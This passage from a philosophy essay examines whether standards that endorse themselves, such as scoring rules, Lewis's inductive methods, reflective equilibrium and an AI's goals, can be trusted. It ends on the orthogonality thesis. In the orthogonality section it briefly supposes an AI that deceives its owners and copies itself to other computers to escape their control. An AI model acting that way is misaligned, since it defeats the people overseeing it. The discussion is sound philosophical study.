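Vera learns much less from passing the test. Under the squared penalty, every credence passes, because someone with credence c expects a penalty of c(1 − c) + (r − c)² for forecasting r, which is lowest when r = c. Suppose Hugo is only 20% sure of rain. The table shows how each of them scores both forecasts, and how the forecasts would do over 100 similar days if it rained on 20 of them.

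| Forecast | Expected penalty, by Vera's credence | Expected penalty, by Hugo's credence | Average penalty over the 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Vera and Hugo each expect their own forecast to do better. The last column shows that Hugo was right, but Vera couldn't have found this out by consulting her credence again.

The cup and plate functions also each give themselves the higher score. They have an equivalent of the last column only if some goals really are more worth having than others. If some are, a function's approval of itself is no more evidence of its merits than Vera's is of the weather. If none are, the function has no such merits for its approval to be evidence of.

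### Methods that recommend a rival

The same question arises about methods of learning from evidence. Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no competing method is more accurate. He compares choosing a method this way to choosing a consumer magazine by the rankings consumer magazines give of consumer magazines, which don't help until you know which magazine to believe.

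Immodesty is easy to achieve. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes." But a method that isn't immodest estimates that some other method is more accurate, so anyone who trusted it would have to switch. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary but not sufficient for an adequate method. He calls it a necessary condition for "stable trust".

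To find out how much this condition excludes, Lewis applied it to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose a robot has 16 bags of clay, some perhaps red and some perhaps white. To estimate the chance that the next bag is red, it adds λ imaginary bags, half of each colour, to the bags it has opened:

(red bags opened + λ/2) / (all bags opened + λ)

A larger λ makes the robot more cautious. If it has opened one bag and found red clay, λ = 2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the next bag is red, and λ = 0 gives a probability of 1.

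Lewis measured accuracy by the squared error in estimates of how common each kind is. For the robot that has opened one red bag, his equation simplifies. A robot that uses λ will estimate that the most accurate method in the family is the one with

15λ / (λ + 16)

in place of λ. A robot that starts with λ = 2 will therefore switch to about 1.67. Its new method will recommend 1.42, the next will recommend 1.22, and so on towards 0. Only λ = 0 recommends itself. By that method, a single red bag makes it certain that all the others are red.

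The robot starts with a sensible method and follows its recommendations at every step, but this leads it towards a method that Lewis considers extremely unreasonable. He proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest for any given sample, and that this method is λ = 0 whenever the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing.

Lewis still required immodesty, but he rejected as absurd the result that we should jump to conclusions. He thought we might consider methods outside the family, though he preferred to change the measure of accuracy. He therefore used a judgement about what is reasonable to correct the test.

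A critic argued that Lewis had set up the equations incorrectly, and that every eligible method in the family would pass the corrected test, making it useless for choosing among them. In a later reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, Lewis still wrote that immodesty seems to be a condition of stable trust. They disagreed about how many methods pass, but we need some other standard whether every method passes or only an absurd one does.

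### Different routes to a consistent view

A search for reflective equilibrium has a similar stopping rule. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes the search as ending when a person no longer wants to change her values or her rules for revising them. At that point, "the morality judges itself", and the definition of the endpoint doesn't refer to the values she began with. The post warns that such a process can have many different endpoints.

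Carlsmith's three claims show how someone's conclusions can depend on the order in which she considers the claims. Suppose she takes them one at a time and accepts each unless it conflicts with those she has already accepted. If she considers them in the order listed, she will accept the first two and decide that there must be a moral difference between nearby and distant children. If she leaves the claim about buying the suit until last, she will decide that she ought to donate the money. If she leaves the claim about the nearby child until last, she will decide that she may let the child drown. Each view is consistent, and whichever she adopts, she can use it to criticise the other two.

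Rawls's method is less mechanical because she can return to an earlier claim and ask which of the three she is least sure of. This might lead her to rescue the child in all three cases. But how sure she feels may depend on the order. After years of defending her purchases, she may be more confident that they are acceptable than she is that distance makes no difference.

Some mistakes are also much easier to make than to undo. The post gives the example of someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. If she drops one of these values altogether, the conflict disappears, so she finds her values easier to reconcile and has no reason to bring the dropped one back. If each round of reflection has a 1% chance of making her drop one of the two, the probability that she still has both is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

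The post suggests several remedies, including preventing errors, staying close to the starting point, and working out what bad endpoints have in common so we can avoid them. The last two add a standard besides self-approval. One reader proposed a rule that resolving a conflict must never make a morality simpler, which would stop people from discarding half of what they care about. But another pointed out that replacing separate moral rules for different races with one set for everyone might make a morality both simpler and more consistent, and the proposed rule would then forbid that improvement.

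We might instead ask what a person would value if she reflected under ideal conditions, with all the relevant information and no bias. This would correct some ordinary mistakes. Someone who donates to a fraudulent charity because she wants to help children would stop if she knew where her money went, and her own values give her a reason to stop.

But more information may not settle how much honesty is worth when it conflicts with kindness. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a bias, which arguments to consider first and when to stop. If these decisions are based on the person's present values, those values don't get the scrutiny that the procedure was supposed to provide. If they are based on her idealised values, we first need to know which idealised version of her to ask, which is the same problem we had with Lewis's magazines. The series of procedures for choosing procedures has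 no obvious last member, and neither does the series of preferences about preferences.

Different procedures might still agree on much. If someone's disapproval of cruelty survived every order of reflection and every reasonable account of bias, it would be a stable part of her outlook and not just a result of where she happened to start. She would then have a good reason to rely on it when deciding what she stands for. But a person who started with other values could have an equally stable taste for cruelty.

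### Examining a mind with that same mind

All these tests use an outlook to assess itself, which seems circular. Yudkowsky accepts some of this circularity. In *My Kind of Reflection*, he says it is fine to judge whether induction will keep working by using induction, that is, by expecting the future to resemble the past. His reason is that we can only examine our minds with the minds we have. Even if we let a computer program judge our reasoning, we would have used our own reasoning to choose the program.

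We can't avoid the circle, but it supports bad methods as readily as good ones. Suppose a method of prediction has succeeded s times and failed f times. A familiar rule for estimating the chance that it will succeed next time is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

A contrarian who expects the opposite of what has usually happened could instead use f + 1 in the numerator, where f is the number of failures. If ordinary induction has succeeded 98 times in 100, the familiar rule gives it a 99/102, or 97%, chance of succeeding next time. If the contrarian's method has failed 98 times in 100, the contrarian's rule also gives it a 97% chance, because the rule counts past failures as evidence that the method will succeed next time.

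Yudkowsky answers that we should also use everything else we know. We can explain how creatures that learned from experience came to exist, and why natural selection would have eliminated contrarians, who would keep returning to the plants that had poisoned them. The contrarian may reject this explanation, but Yudkowsky doesn't think an argument has to persuade every possible mind to be good.

The answer is less helpful for values. Natural selection favoured accurate beliefs about poisonous plants because animals with false ones died. It favoured love of one's children because parents who had it left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not such love was good. For that history to support the value, we would need some reason to think that what helped our ancestors reproduce is also worth wanting, but plenty of what helped them, such as hostility to strangers, is hard to endorse.

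Yudkowsky's point does refute a general complaint against reflection. We shouldn't reject a value merely because we used our own values to examine it, since we would then have to reject every value, including those that motivated the complaint. But the plate robot could use the same argument to defend its values.

### Would a more intelligent agent find fault with its goal?

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. This implies that a more intelligent agent needn't be harder to satisfy. A brilliant cup robot could read all of moral philosophy and still value only cups. The thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely, or that the goals of the machines we build will have nothing to do with how we train them.

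Bostrom defends the thesis for intelligence understood roughly as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Some philosophers object that this sense is too narrow to support the usual argument that superintelligent machines are dangerous, because that argument also claims that machines may surpass us in *general* intelligence and escape our control. Human general intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. If machines have all our intellectual abilities, they can ask this too, and we can't assume that they will pursue just any goal. If they have only skill at means and ends, the critics say, we haven't shown that they would surpass us in the way the argument requires.

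A defender can reply that a machine doesn't need every human ability to be dangerous. One that could out-plan its owners, deceive them and copy itself to other computers might escape their control without ever wondering whether cups matter. The critics would then have to show that nobody can plan that well without also being disposed to revise their final goals. They can point out that good planners constantly question their assumptions, and that it would be odd to exempt one. But the robot can also consider whether cups are worth making, understand every argument against them, and still choose its actions by counting cups, just as an atheist can become an expert on what a religion requires.

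Another argument against the thesis starts from the fact that most goals are vague. For example, it is unclear whether a thimble or a bowl with a handle counts as a cup. A robot with an unclear goal has to interpret it, and an intelligent one might look for the interpretation that best fits everything else it knows, including what its designers wanted. It might also have to reconcile its present goal with the different goals of its earlier and later selves. Once it gives weight to their goals, the argument continues, it has no principled reason to ignore everyone else's. The search for a coherent goal would then lead it towards something like ethics.

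Each step needs a premise that intelligence alone doesn't supply. Two equally intelligent robots could choose different arbitrary definitions of a cup. A robot would consult its designers' wishes only if its rule for interpreting its goal gave those wishes some weight, as a value learner's rule might. The cup robot cares about its later selves only because they will make cups. It can ignore everyone else's goals without being incoherent, because a goal doesn't contradict itself by leaving something out.

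The argument is stronger for a machine that learned complicated goals from people. Such a machine may already give some weight to fairness or to other people's wishes, and greater intelligence could help it notice where its other goals conflict with these values. But it might restore consistency by dropping fairness.

A moral realist may think that a very intelligent agent would discover moral truths and that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being motivated to act on it. If both claims are true, an agent that knew enough about ethics could not remain devoted only to making cups. Bostrom replies that an agent might be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty makes moral knowledge motivating. The realist can call such an agent less than fully rational, but it would still make cups.

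People sometimes abandon goals after thinking about them, because they have many values and can use some to criticise others. A woman who loves expensive suits can question that love if she also cares about drowning children. The cup robot has one complete function and no other value that could count against it, so greater intelligence gives it better ways to make cups. It might still replace its function in special cases, such as when the goal is self-effacing, but only because it expected more cups as a result. Whether reflection would change a machine's goals therefore depends largely on whether the machine is built like the robot or has values as mixed as ours.
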